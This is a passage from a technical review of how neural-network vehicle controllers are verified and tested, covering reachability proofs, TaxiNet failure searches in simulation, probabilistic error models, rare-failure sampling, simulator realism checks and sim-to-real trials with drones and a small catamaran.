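In the inconclusive case, the computed set touched the forbidden zone in the eleventh second. The vehicle may have entered the zone, or the boxes may have been too large.

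Manzanas Lopez and colleagues varied the starting value of each of the eight state variables by only 0.0001 in either direction, so each proof gives little more information than one ordinary simulation of the same model from the same starting point. They argue that the four scenarios represent a wide range because the controller responds only to the distance and the closest approach. But four regions this small leave nearly all combinations of those two numbers unchecked.

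### Does the model error fit in the margin?

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues checked their linear equations by giving the same commands to the equations and the simulated vehicle, then comparing the two paths. The positions differed by about 0.6 m on average, which the researchers considered small for a vehicle 2 m long that travels at 1.5 m/s.

The proof does not allow for this error. The published algorithm computes the reachable set of the linear model and checks whether it overlaps the forbidden zone, without enlarging either. The error would therefore have to fit inside the 2 m margin, which must also cover the sizes of the vehicle and the obstacle. If the model tracks the centre of the vehicle, the bow is 1 m ahead of that point, and the corners of the obstacle are 0.71 m from the obstacle's centre. The vehicle can then touch the obstacle when the two centres are 1.71 m apart, which leaves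 0.29 m of the margin, about half the average error of 0.6 m.

The linear model's error doesn't matter in the last scenario, where the vehicle stays 12 m away. In a closer pass, the linear model could satisfy the requirement while the simulated vehicle hits the box. To cover this case, the team would have to find an upper limit on the error, instead of an average, and add it to every reachable set. An upper limit is harder to establish because one comparison run shows only the errors on that run.

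The 0.6 m also measures only the difference between the linear model and the simulator. The simulator itself differs from a real vehicle in the sea, and the two substitute networks add further errors, which Manzanas Lopez and colleagues do not quantify.

### Tools in 2025 and 2026

Newer tools reduce over-approximation by keeping more of the links between variables that interval propagation loses. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents one such tool, CLIPPER. It treats the equations of motion as extra layers of the network, so that it can pass linear bounds through both together over many time steps. If the bounds are too loose, CLIPPER uses branch-and-bound, in which it can split on a neuron or on the range of a state variable at any time step.

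CLIPPER produced a usable result on ten of 12 problems from an annual competition for closed-loop verification, more than any of the five other tools in the comparison. In one problem, a car starts 79 to 100 m behind another car, which brakes suddenly. CLIPPER took half a second to prove that the following car keeps a safe distance for five seconds. The best of the other tools, CORA, solved eight problems and was often more precise than CLIPPER.

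No tool in the comparison settled the quadrotor problem, which is to prove that the drone reaches a set height within five seconds from any starting position and velocity within 0.4 units of zero in each direction. The quadrotor has 12 state variables, and its controller has three hidden layers of 64 neurons, somewhat larger than the PX4 network. The number of variables is not the only obstacle, because CLIPPER computed reachable sets in 15 seconds for an aircraft model that also has 12, although the requirement was false for that model.

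Akinwande and colleagues also found that the network was not the main source of error. CLIPPER never split a neuron in any of the 12 problems, because the expected improvement from splitting a state variable was always larger. In a car model whose controller has 500 neurons, only seven neurons could switch between active and inactive in the first pass. Better network verifiers alone would therefore help little with small controllers like these, where the difficulty lies in the equations of motion.

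The proofs also cover a narrower range of conditions than a real car would meet. In the same car model, the starting positions fill a square 0.05 units wide, or 5 cm if the unit is a metre, and the analysis covers ten seconds. All 12 problems simplify motion by having the vehicle move in discrete time steps rather than continuously.

*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) describes another method from the same group, which combines forward and backward analysis, as in the example of the drone and the wall. To prove that a vehicle avoids an obstacle, FABRIC moves the starting set forwards for most of the time period and the obstacle backwards for the rest, and checks that the two sets do not meet. To prove that the vehicle reaches a goal, FABRIC needs a backward set of states that are certain to reach the goal. Any error in this set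 must make it too small, since a set that is too large could include states that miss the goal.

For the car model with the largest controller, the forward method alone took 2,928 seconds to prove both kinds of property. FABRIC took 385 seconds for the goal and 409 for the obstacle, or 793 in total. On a model of an aircraft's orientation with six state variables, FABRIC took nearly twice as long as the forward method. It was also slower on the easiest problem, because the backward analysis took more time than it saved.

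Real designs can be harder to verify than competition problems. Researchers have tried to verify a neural network that steers a centimetre-scale gliding drone, modelled on the winged seed of the climbing plant *Alsomitra macrocarpa*. The network is meant to keep the drone close to a target path as the wind carries it. Such drones could monitor weather or pollution. Training the network to resist small changes in its inputs improved its performance and robustness to a limited extent. But the system was so complex that the researchers could apply reachability analysis only on a reduced scale, and they concluded that verifying it properly would require better tools.

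### Proofs without a time limit

Bak and Tran's backward search continues until it finds a collision or no earlier states are left, but the forward analyses stop after a set time, such as 5 or 30 seconds, so they do not rule out a later collision. Running a forward analysis for longer takes a lot of computation, and the over-approximation can keep growing.

For some systems, analysis of a single time step can prove safety for all later times. The drone near the wall starts within 1 m of its hover point and is within 0.5 m one second later. It is then back inside the set from which it started, so the same calculation applies to every later second and proves that the drone never hits the wall. Engineers often describe the edge of such a set with a formula called a barrier function.

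This also turns a closed-loop problem into an open-loop one. The drone stays within 1 m of the hover point if, at every position *x* in that region, the speed the network commands lies between −1 − *x* and 1 − *x*. An ordinary verifier can check this condition without following the drone through time.

VerSAILLE, a method from 2024, applies this idea to more complicated vehicles. Engineers first use a formal logic for moving systems to prove that any controller that follows a certain rule will keep the vehicle safe indefinitely. For a car, the rule might be to brake whenever the gap ahead is shorter than the stopping distance. A verifier then checks that the network follows the rule for every input.

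Deriving such a rule takes an expert, and a strict rule can reject a safe network. For example, a network that lets the drone drift 1.2 m from the hover point and then brings it back would fail the test above, even though the drone never comes near the wall.

### The unproved model

A proof of this kind relies on equations describing the vehicle and its surroundings, and those equations may be wrong. In the ACAS Xu model, for example, the ownship turns at exactly 3 degrees a second, which a real aircraft does not do. Critics of proof-based guarantees object that mathematics cannot show that a real vehicle, the water around it or the pilot of another aircraft will behave as modelled. On this view, a proof moves the uncertainty from the controller to the model, where people may be less likely to look for it. The Vanderbilt study supports this objection because its model error was larger than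 the spare room in its safety margin.

The objection is much weaker against counterexamples. If networks steer an aircraft into a collision even when its sensors are perfect and its turns are instant, the networks have a fault, whether or not real sensors are perfect. Noise might prevent that collision, especially one that fell short of the limit by only 1.5 feet, but no designer would want to rely on that. So far, the search for proofs has arguably been more useful for finding failures than for producing guarantees.

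A proof can also allow for some of the model's error by including it in the model. Suppose gusts push the hovering drone by up to *w* metres in each second. If the drone starts within 1 m of the hover point, it will be within 0.5 + *w* metres of that point a second later. The proof therefore still works as long as *w* is no more than 0.5. It now assumes that no gust moves the drone by more than half a metre in a second, which the team can test with measurements.

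Measuring how often gusts exceed the strength assumed in the proof brings back the problem of rare events. By the 3/*n* bound, the team would need 3 million hours of independent wind records to show that such gusts come less than once per million hours. But a weather mast can record wind without risking a drone, and old records remain valid when the team retrains the network, because the wind does not depend on the weights. A record of flights without failures loses much of its value with each retraining. With the wind records, the team can rerun the proof on the new network.

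This approach works less well when the disturbance comes from other people. An engineer can measure how far a gust pushes a drone and add a margin, but cannot set a similar limit on what another pilot might do. If the model allows every possible manoeuvre, a faster intruder can always turn towards the ownship and catch it, so no controller would pass. The model therefore has to exclude some manoeuvres, and the proof holds only while real pilots avoid them. This makes the case for proofs strongest for controllers that handle wind, currents and the vehicle's own motion, which engineers can measure, and weakest for those that handle traffic.

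Cameras pose a similar problem, because nobody has equations for everything a camera might see. Akinwande and colleagues also applied CLIPPER to a simulated car that brakes for a stopped obstacle, with an image generator in place of the real camera view. An earlier analysis had divided all combinations of distance and speed into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 of them undecided. CLIPPER settled 1,116 of these, but in 1,105 the car would roll to a stop in time even if the network never braked, so only 11 of the settled cells required analysis of the network. The remaining 2,752 cells are still undecided, and even a complete proof would cover only the images that the generator can produce.

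## Simulation tests of camera-guided vehicles

Proofs about a vehicle and its controller are hard to extend to the camera, because they would need an equation that gives the brightness of every pixel from every position, in all light and weather, with every shadow and tyre mark. A simulator can generate the images, but its rendering code is too complex for a verifier to compute bounds on its output. Engineers therefore run camera-guided vehicles in simulators and look for failures.

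Much of the research on testing camera-guided vehicles in simulation has used TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that helps an aircraft follow the centreline of a runway or taxiway. The task is much like keeping a car in its lane. A camera on the right wing takes an image of 360 by 200 pixels, or 216,000 numbers. From this image, the network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the centreline. A hand-written controller turns the two estimates into a steering command.

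### Searching for failures in a flight simulator

Falsification is an automated search for a case in which a system breaks its specification. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) applied it to TaxiNet in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, using the VerifAI toolkit to generate tests and the flight simulator X-Plane to run them. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. Boeing supplied the network but did not describe its training images, so the researchers could not aim their tests at known gaps in those images.

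Each test set six conditions: the aircraft's position along and across the runway, its heading, the time of day, the type of cloud and the amount of rain. TaxiNet then steered for 30 simulated seconds. Because the aircraft could start up to 8 m from the centreline and 30 degrees off course, it had ten seconds to get within 1.5 m of the centreline and then had to stay there.

VerifAI gives each run a score as well as a pass or fail. Under Boeing's original requirement, a run scores 0.3 if the aircraft's largest deviation is 1.2 m, and −0.5 if it is 2 m. A search algorithm can use these scores to move towards a failure even while every run still passes.

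TaxiNet failed so often that random tests were enough to find failures. In more than 4,000 runs, it met the requirement in only 55.2 per cent and left the runway in 9.1 per cent. The aircraft could always have reached the centreline in time from the starting positions chosen for the tests. Normal taxiing seldom starts so far off course, however, so these figures are not its failure rates. When the controller received the true position and heading instead of the network's estimates, it passed the tests it had failed, which showed that the network was responsible for the failures.

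Plots of the scores against each condition pointed to the causes. TaxiNet consistently failed in the dim light of early morning. It also veered about 30 m off course when it started 1,350 to 1,500 m along the runway, where another runway crosses and interrupts the markings. On clear afternoons, the results were erratic even though the image was bright. The aircraft's shadow enters the image shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. When Fremont and colleagues turned off shadows in X-Plane, the erratic results disappeared.

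They then trained new versions of the network on the same number of images as before, but drawn from a wider range of conditions:

| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Conditions spread evenly over the range | 83% | 0.6% |
| More images from the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

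After retraining, the network's performance no longer depended on time of day or cloud. At the intersection, the last version usually stayed on the runway but still strayed by several metres, and it did worse than the other retrained versions along the rest of the runway. Adding more examples of a known failure could even make the network perform worse. It passed 85 per cent of runs when the researchers enlarged the random training set by 20 per cent with further random images, but only 73 per cent when the extra images all came from the intersection. A team that repairs one failure this way therefore has to repeat all its other tests. Fremont and colleagues note that a 14 per cent failure rate is far too high for a safety-critical system, though TaxiNet is a prototype that Boeing never meant to deploy.

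### Working back from the edge of the runway

The intersection was easy to find because it affects about 150 m of a 2,000 m range, but random tests can miss a failure that needs a particular combination of position and heading. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, searched backwards for such failures, much as Bak and Tran did from aircraft collisions.

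The analysis used a grid of the aircraft's position across the runway, its position along the runway and its heading, with 101 values for each. At each of the roughly one million grid points, X-Plane drew an image, from which the network and controller produced a steering command. A numerical method could then use these commands to work backwards from the runway edge, 10 m from the centreline, and find all the states from which the aircraft would eventually cross that edge.

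This took about 6.5 hours. Simulating a separate run from every point would have taken an estimated 67.5 days, because each run needs a new image at every step.

To isolate failures caused by vision, Chakraborty and Bansal repeated the calculation for an aircraft with the same controller and perfect position estimates. Some states were unsafe only with the network. In one of them, 110 m along the runway, the network mistook a marking at the side for the centreline and steered the aircraft off the runway. When the researchers covered the marking in the images with a patch of plain runway, the aircraft taxied correctly. Random simulation needed 145 runs on average to produce this failure.

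At night, the aircraft was safe from the same starting state, because the marking was too dark for the network to detect. But 190 m along the runway, near the left edge, it was safe in the morning and unsafe at night, when the centreline was too dark. A team that assumed darkness is always harder and tested only at night would have missed the problem with the marking.

The method gives an approximation, not a proof, because the network might behave differently between grid points. It also slows as the number of state variables grows. For an indoor robot with five state variables, Chakraborty and Bansal needed 24 million images, which took six days to draw and process. At that speed, analyzing a drone with 12 state variables, using only ten values for each, would take nearly 700 years.

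### Replacing the camera with error probabilities

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, avoided the problem of modelling images by measuring how often the network is wrong. They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images with known positions and headings, and sorted its estimates into five classes of position and three of heading. The results for heading were:

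| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

These percentages replace the camera and the network in the model of the whole system. At each step, the model draws a random estimate according to the measured probabilities, and the controller responds to it. A probabilistic model checker then calculates the chance that the aircraft ever reaches a failure state. The network's size doesn't matter because the calculation doesn't use its weights.

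In a simplified version with only three headings (left, straight and right), the controller steers right when the estimated heading is left, and left when it is right. Steering right changes a straight heading to a right heading. If the aircraft is already heading right, steering right turns it too far, which counts as a failure.

From a straight heading, the aircraft therefore has a 30.4 per cent chance of heading right one step later, because the network wrongly estimated "left". From there it has a 51.6 per cent chance of straightening out, a 37.7 per cent chance of staying as it is and a 10.7 per cent chance of failing. Multiplying and adding these chances step by step gives:

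| Step | Straight | Left | Right | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 67.5% | 2.1% | 30.4% | 0% |
| 2 | 63.3% | 1.5% | 32.0% | 3.3% |
| 3 | 60.6% | 1.4% | 31.3% | 6.7% |

The 3.3 per cent at step 2, for example, is 30.4 per cent of 10.7 per cent. The chance of failure rises to about 28 per cent within ten steps and 50 per cent within 20.

The calculation also shows which errors lead to failure. The network's most common error is estimating "left" when the aircraft is heading straight, but the aircraft can recover from that. Every failure in this example ends with the network estimating "left" when the aircraft is heading right. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that the network does worse on right headings because of the camera's position. Chakraborty and Bansal similarly found that the aircraft was unsafe in more states to the right of the centreline than to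 the left, because its right-wing camera captures less of the runway there.

Analysing the full model, which includes position as well as heading, takes less than a tenth of a second for 30 steps. The measured percentages are uncertain, however. The network never estimated "right" in 2,101 images with a left heading, but by the 3/*n* bound the true error rate could still be as high as one in 700. Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals for the final result, but could not analyse more than four steps in two hours.

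A more serious weakness is that the model draws each estimate independently of the one before. Real errors persist, because a shadow that misleads the network in one image is still there in the next. Suppose shadows make the network estimate "left" in 10.7 per cent of places, whatever the heading. An aircraft that starts straight in one of those places fails in two steps, so the chance of failure after two steps is at least 10.7 per cent, more than three times the 3.3 per cent in the table.

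### Error rates in different light

The method assumes that the conditions in use match those in the measured images. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, tested this assumption by splitting a TaxiNet dataset into bright and dark images. The network classified the heading correctly in 91.25 per cent of bright images but only 53.87 per cent of dark ones. They then calculated the worst-case chance of failure over two stretches of 20 steps, for an aircraft with at least a 90 per cent chance of starting straight and on the centreline:

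| Light in the two stretches | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| One error table for all images together | 30.7% |

A team that relied on the combined figure would overstate the risk in bright light by a factor of ten and understate it by almost half in the dark. Separate tables fix this only for differences the team knows about. The side marking, which nobody thought to record, would need a table for each part of the runway.

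Watson and colleagues also deal with light that changes unpredictably. Suppose the chance of failure is at most ε in every stretch, bright or dark, provided the aircraft starts within certain limits, and suppose it ends each stretch within the same limits. The chance of failure over *k* stretches in any order is then at most

1 − (1 − ε)^*k*

For instance, if ε is 3 per cent, ten stretches give a bound of 26 per cent. In practice, the dark stretches make ε much larger, so restricting the vehicles to good light would improve safety more than a better calculation would.

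A team can also start by working out what the network must get right. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) describes an algorithm that analyses only the controller and the aircraft, and finds all the sequences of estimates that keep the aircraft safe. In the three-heading example, the resulting rule would forbid an estimate of "left" whenever the aircraft heads right. This rule needs no model of the camera and no error rates. The team can use it as a specification for training and testing the network, and a version based only on the network's estimates can serve as a monitor in operation. For use in operation, researchers have also tried statistical "conformal shields" on taxiing aircraft.

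### Learned models that draw the images

Error tables don't describe what is in an image. A proof can cover images if it includes an image generator, but only those the generator can produce. An early generator for TaxiNet took as input the aircraft's position and heading and two other numbers that altered the image. Ladner and colleagues still list this generator, joined to the taxiing network, among the 2026 competition benchmarks. The two extra numbers have no physical meaning, so an engineer could not tell which light or weather a proof covers, even if it covers the numbers' full range.

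*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) replaces those numbers with physical quantities such as lighting. Each quantity has a set range, so a proof over all the ranges covers a set of conditions that can be described. The paper uses a world model, which is a network that learns to predict what a vehicle would observe. The model is stochastic, meaning that it can produce different images for the same position.

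The world models also produce better images than the earlier generators, although they are much smaller. For taxiing, a world model with 50,000 weights scored 0.867 for structural similarity (1 means identical images), while a generator with 2.76 million weights scored 0.855. For colour images of a road, the world model scored 0.823 and the generator 0.489.

Akinwande and colleagues measured only image quality for the taxiing aircraft. They tried to prove safety for the simulated car that brakes for a stopped obstacle, on which an earlier verifier had left 3,868 of 10,000 cells undecided. A new procedure first simulates many runs from each cell to look for a crash. If it finds none, it bounds the car's motion forwards from the start and backwards from the obstacle. With the original grey-scale generator, it decided every cell in 1,043 hours of graphics-processor time, proving 6,536 safe and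 finding a crash in the other 3,464. With the colour world model, it has so far proved 4,677 cells safe and found crashes in 3,498. Nearly all of the remaining 1,825 are still unanalysed.

A crash in a cell does not necessarily mean the network made a mistake. At full braking the car slows by 7.9 m/s every second, so it needs 25 m to stop from 20 m/s, and no controller could avoid an obstacle closer than that.

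The colour result also depends on a less accurate perception network. The original network uses attention, which is hard for verifiers to bound, so Akinwande and colleagues substituted a simpler one. In ten hours of processor time, they proved 120 cells safe with the simpler network and only ten with the original. But the simpler network's distance estimates had an average error of 0.38 m, compared with 0.17 m for the original.

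The world model was trained on simulated images, so its images differ from a real camera's both because the model's output doesn't exactly match the simulator's and because the simulator's output doesn't exactly match real roads. The similarity scores measure only the difference between the world model and the simulator.

### Finding rare failures in fewer runs

TaxiNet fails in a large share of runs, but a vehicle that is nearly ready for use might fail only once in millions of runs. Two techniques help find these rare failures in a reasonable number of simulations.

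Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely way a system can fail. At every step of a run, an algorithm chooses a disturbance, such as a gust or a change in the image. Its score is higher when the disturbances are likelier and is cut sharply if the run ends without a failure. Over many runs it learns, usually by reinforcement learning, to cause failures with the most likely disturbances it can find. In the three-heading example, the most likely failure would be two estimates of "left" in a row, with a chance of 3.3 per cent. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied the method to an aircraft taxiing by camera. It found failures that needed less unusual image changes than the failures found by the comparison methods.

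Finding the most likely failure helps with debugging but does not give the overall failure rate. In the same example, the aircraft has a 10 per cent chance of failing within four steps, and the most likely failure sequence accounts for only a third of that.

Importance sampling does estimate the overall rate. The team deliberately tests dangerous conditions more often than they occur, and then corrects for having done so. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of conditions *x* in actual use and *q*(*x*) their probability in the tests. After *N* runs, the estimate is

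failure rate ≈ (1/*N*) × the sum of *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) over all failed runs

Suppose the sun is low in one run in 1,000, the aircraft fails in a tenth of those runs, and it never fails otherwise. The true failure rate is one in 10,000, so a team would need about 100,000 random runs to see ten failures. If the team sets half its tests in low sun, it needs about 200. It then weights each failure by low sun's true frequency divided by its frequency in the tests, which is 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The estimated failure rate is 10 × 0.002/200, or one in 10,000, which matches the true rate.

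The saving depends on knowing which conditions are dangerous. VerifAI can find them with the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly shifts the tests towards the conditions that produced the worst scores. For the version of TaxiNet retrained on random conditions, the method took about 1,200 runs to place about 79 per cent of its tests at 1,400 to 1,600 m, near the intersection. Only about 1 per cent went to stretches that make up 70 per cent of the range.

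Simulation tests give a poor estimate of the failure rate if only 1 per cent of them cover conditions that make up 70 per cent of normal use. To correct for the mismatch, each failure is weighted by how common its conditions are in normal use relative to the tests. In 1,000 runs, only about ten would cover the neglected conditions, and a single failure there would have a weight of about 70 and add 7 percentage points to the estimate. Ten passes would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above 26 per cent in those conditions. The usual precaution is to draw a fixed share of tests from normal use. If half the tests are drawn this way, no failure can have a weight above 2.

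In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained simulated drivers to behave dangerously at critical moments. They used only those moments for training because most driving is uneventful. They then tested a real automated car on test tracks among virtual traffic, and reported that their method made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

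Combinations of real cars and virtual surroundings have since become common. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real driving, 28 of which used a real vehicle on the road in this way. Fifty of the studies covered the realism of surrounding traffic, making it one of the most common subjects. Realistic traffic matters a great deal for importance sampling, because the correction needs *p*(*x*), the rate at which real drivers do dangerous things. If that rate is wrong by a factor of ten, the estimated failure rate can be wrong by the same factor.

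### Failures the simulator does not draw

No method of searching a simulator can find failures that the simulator cannot produce. In the TaxiNet experiments, the afternoon problem did not appear in X-Plane when shadows were turned off, so a team using a simulator without shadows would have concluded that clear afternoons were safe. X-Plane also seemed to draw rain only when its rain setting was at about 25 per cent or more, so Fremont and colleagues left lighter rain out of their tests. They wrote an add-on to test tyre marks, which turned out to have little effect, but testers can only add conditions that they think of.

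Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish two ways a simulator can mislead. It causes false confidence if it leaves out conditions that make the real vehicle fail, and false alarms if it produces failures that do not occur in reality. False alarms waste engineers' time, but engineers can identify them by trying to reproduce the failure on the real vehicle. False confidence is more dangerous because the simulation shows no failure to investigate.

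### Checking a simulator against reality

Of the 235 studies in the review, 94 per cent report some check on their results, and 132 directly compare simulated cases with real ones. But the checks are often narrow, and only 61 studies report more than one of four kinds of measurement: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes. A simulator can score well on the realism of its images without anyone knowing whether a car would brake at the same moment in simulation and on the road.

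Some comparisons of simulation with reality show only that performance changes in the same direction in both. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) reports 10,782 simulated scenarios and a limited set of experiments with a physical vehicle. Perception got worse in difficult conditions in both, as expected. This result supports the choice of conditions to study, but a team cannot use it to convert a simulated failure rate into a real one.

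*From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) proposes a stricter two-part check for simulated rain. Engineers first compare the simulated rain with measurements of real rain, instead of trusting the intensity setting. They then check that a perception network's performance declines in the same pattern in simulated and real rain.

A high rate of agreement can also be misleading. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) describes a test of a system that monitors a car's interior. Researchers rebuilt simulated scenes in a real vehicle, using a doll as the baby, and compared 53 pairs of images. The system's results agreed for 89 per cent of the features, which the researchers took as support for using simulation in early testing. But agreement includes features that the system got right in both versions. If it got 89 of 100 features right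 in both and the other 11 wrong only in simulation, agreement would be 89 per cent even though none of the simulated failures occurred in reality. The share of simulated failures that recur in the real scene is a more useful measure for a search meant to find failures.

A network can give the same output for real and simulated images for different reasons. It might detect a real car by its outline and a simulated one by an unnaturally sharp shadow. Under a simulated cloudy sky, it might then miss a car that it would detect in reality. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, compared which parts of matched real and synthetic images determined a network's output. They tested ten image generators with three perception systems. How closely the images or outputs matched was a poor indicator of whether the systems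 relied on the same evidence. The method also detected a difference that the researchers had planted and that a comparison of outputs missed. *C-DFF* (2026) makes a similar comparison in terms of recognisable concepts in the scene, which gives engineers a better idea of what to correct in the simulator.

These checks need a real image to match each simulated one, and teams are least likely to have real images of the rare and dangerous conditions they most need to simulate. Practitioners deal with this partly by limiting what they use simulation for. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, reports that participants judged a simulator by its purpose and said that one good enough for testing planning or control might be unsuitable for perception. On that view, the TaxiNet runs are reasonable evidence that the hand-written controller can reach the centreline when its position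 estimates are correct, since this depends only on how the simulated aircraft moves. They are much weaker evidence of how often the network's estimates would be correct with images from a real wing-mounted camera.

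## Flight, tank and sea trials of controllers trained in simulation

A simulator with unrealistic images may still model motion well, which is what matters for a controller that gets its position from sensors other than an onboard camera. Many teams therefore train a controller entirely in simulation and then put it on a real vehicle without further training. Trials of such vehicles measure the sim-to-real gap, the difference between a controller's performance in simulation and on the physical vehicle.

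Reinforcement learning takes a huge number of attempts, and many of the early ones end in a crash. In a simulator, crashes do no damage and each attempt takes less time. Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025), in *RAPTOR*, trained separate controllers for 1,000 simulated drones. Each controller practised for a million steps, or nearly three hours of flight, in 31 minutes on one core of a laptop processor.

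### Domain randomisation

The simulated vehicle never matches the real one exactly. Suppose a simulated drone weighs 1 kg and the real one weighs 1.05 kg. A network trained only in that simulation learns the thrust that holds up 1 kg. The real drone sinks until the height error makes the network increase thrust by 5 per cent, and it then hovers below its target height.

Domain randomisation trains a network to tolerate such errors. Before each simulated run, the training program draws quantities such as mass, thrust, drag and delay at random from set ranges. The network therefore trains on a slightly different vehicle each time, and the team hopes that the real vehicle's values fall within those ranges.

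Varying quantities such as mass and drag between simulated runs extends the training data from one vehicle to a family of them, but the coverage is uneven. If the program draws six quantities independently and uniformly from their ranges, one run in ten has a mass in the heaviest tenth of its range. Only one run in a million has all six quantities in their worst tenth. The program also can't vary anything the simulator leaves out, such as a delay between command and thrust.

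Varying a simulated vehicle's properties over wider ranges in training prepares the controller for more vehicles but makes it more cautious. Suppose a drone flies towards a wall at 6 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s², so it needs 3.6 m to stop. If training varies the braking by up to 10 per cent either way, the weakest drone needs 4 m, and with 50 per cent it needs 7.2 m. A network that cannot tell which drone it is flying has to brake early enough for the weakest one, so with the 50 per cent range the normal drone starts to brake 7.2 m from the wall, twice the distance it needs.

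Gräfe, Scherer and colleagues (2026), in *How to Model Your Crazyflie Brushless*, measured the effect of the ranges on a real drone that weighs about 40 grams. Their standard ranges were 10 per cent either way for mass and 20 per cent for inertia, motor response, thrust and torque. They also shifted the centre of gravity by up to 1 cm and tilted the attitude readings by up to 15 degrees. They trained networks with these ranges, with narrower and wider ones, and with none, and then had the drone hover for a few seconds:

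| Controller | Average distance from target |
|---|---|
| Network, no randomisation | 285 mm |
| Network, half the standard ranges | 100 mm |
| Network, standard ranges | 43 mm |
| Network, 1.5 times the standard ranges | 71 mm |
| The drone's conventional controller | 28 mm |

Without randomisation, the drone flew level and stayed stable but held the wrong height, probably because its mass and thrust differed slightly from the model's. With the widest randomisation ranges, its motor commands also became much less steady. Gräfe and colleagues recommend ranges of 10 to 20 per cent for mass, inertia, motor response, thrust and torque. Their advice is based on short hovering tests of one type of drone, using a carefully measured model. A team with a rougher model may need wider ranges and have to accept the loss of accuracy.

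### Racing drones

The University of Zurich trained its Swift drone in simulation, using data from real flights to correct the simulator. In races described in *Nature* in 2023, Swift won 15 of 25 against three human champions. Most of its ten losses were caused by collisions with a gate or its opponent's drone. MonoRace also beat world champions in 2025.

These results show that a network trained in simulation can control a real drone close to its physical limits. They are poor evidence of safety, because a racing team will accept a good chance of a crash for a faster lap. They also cover a very small operating envelope. Eschmann and colleagues point out that racing teams now routinely train a network for a single track, so a new track requires full retraining. Some networks are less specialised. One from 2025 raced two different drones, one with a maximum thrust of about 5.8 times its weight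 and the other with 11 times.

### One network for ten drones

RAPTOR avoids some of the cost of wide ranges by giving the network a memory. A network that remembers how the drone responded to its last few commands can work out roughly what kind of drone it is flying, so it doesn't have to treat every drone as the weakest one. Eschmann and colleagues trained it in three steps:

1. They drew 1,000 sets of properties for simulated drones, including mass, size, thrust and motor delay.
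2. They trained a separate "teacher" network for each drone by reinforcement learning.
3. They had a single "student" network fly all 1,000 drones and trained it to give the commands that each drone's teacher would have given.

The third step resembles DAgger, because the student learns from situations that its own flying produces. No input specifies which drone the student is flying. The student has only 2,084 weights and carries 16 numbers forward from one time step to the next. A linear formula could estimate the drone's thrust-to-weight ratio from those 16 numbers, accounting for 95 per cent of the variation in that ratio between drones. The student had evidently learned to infer at least this property of the drone.

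Eschmann and colleagues then put the network on ten real drones weighing between 32 grams and 2.4 kg. Each drone flew five laps of a figure-eight at each of two speeds. The typical error averaged 11 cm for 10-second laps and 20 cm for 5.5-second laps. On one small drone, the error on the faster laps was 19 cm, slightly more than the 17 cm for a network trained for that drone alone.

Some tests used conditions absent from the training, in which every simulated drone had a rigid frame and four identical propellers. The researchers replaced one, two and then three of a real drone's two-blade propellers with various three-blade ones, and it still flew stably and followed its path. The network also flew a drone with a flexible frame. When someone hit a hovering drone from below hard enough to tip it past 90 degrees, it lost height but recovered.

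Some of the drones bobbed slowly up and down. Eschmann and colleagues reproduced this in simulation by delaying the velocity readings by 10 to 30 milliseconds. They concluded that much of the sim-to-real gap came from delays in the software and equipment around the network. Errors in quantities such as mass mattered less, since the network could adapt to them.

The article gives tracking errors but no total number of flights or crashes, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it. To avoid crashes, the researchers did not push the larger drones to their limits. The fastest flight shown for a large drone may therefore be well below the speed at which the network would fail.

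### A surface vessel tested twice

In *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception*, Batista, Aravecchia and Pradalier (2026) counted their trials and ran each one both in simulation and in the field. Their vehicle is a 1.35 m catamaran that catches floating bottles between its hulls. Control is easier on the surface than underwater, because satellite positioning locates the vessel to within about 2 cm and the network only has to steer in two dimensions.

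The network had to steer the vessel to 15 target points under each of 14 conditions, for a total of 210 simulated trials and 210 matching field trials. A trial counted as a success if the vessel passed within 15 cm of the target on its first approach. A program supplied the target positions, so errors in camera detection could not affect the comparison. The researchers used a different simulator for testing than for training, in case the network had learned to exploit peculiarities of the training simulator.

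| Condition | Successes in simulation | Successes in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven conditions, including added weight, wrong target positions and moderate loss of thrust | 165 of 165 | 165 of 165 |
| Right thruster at half strength | 15 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| Network trained with the wrong actuator model | 14 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
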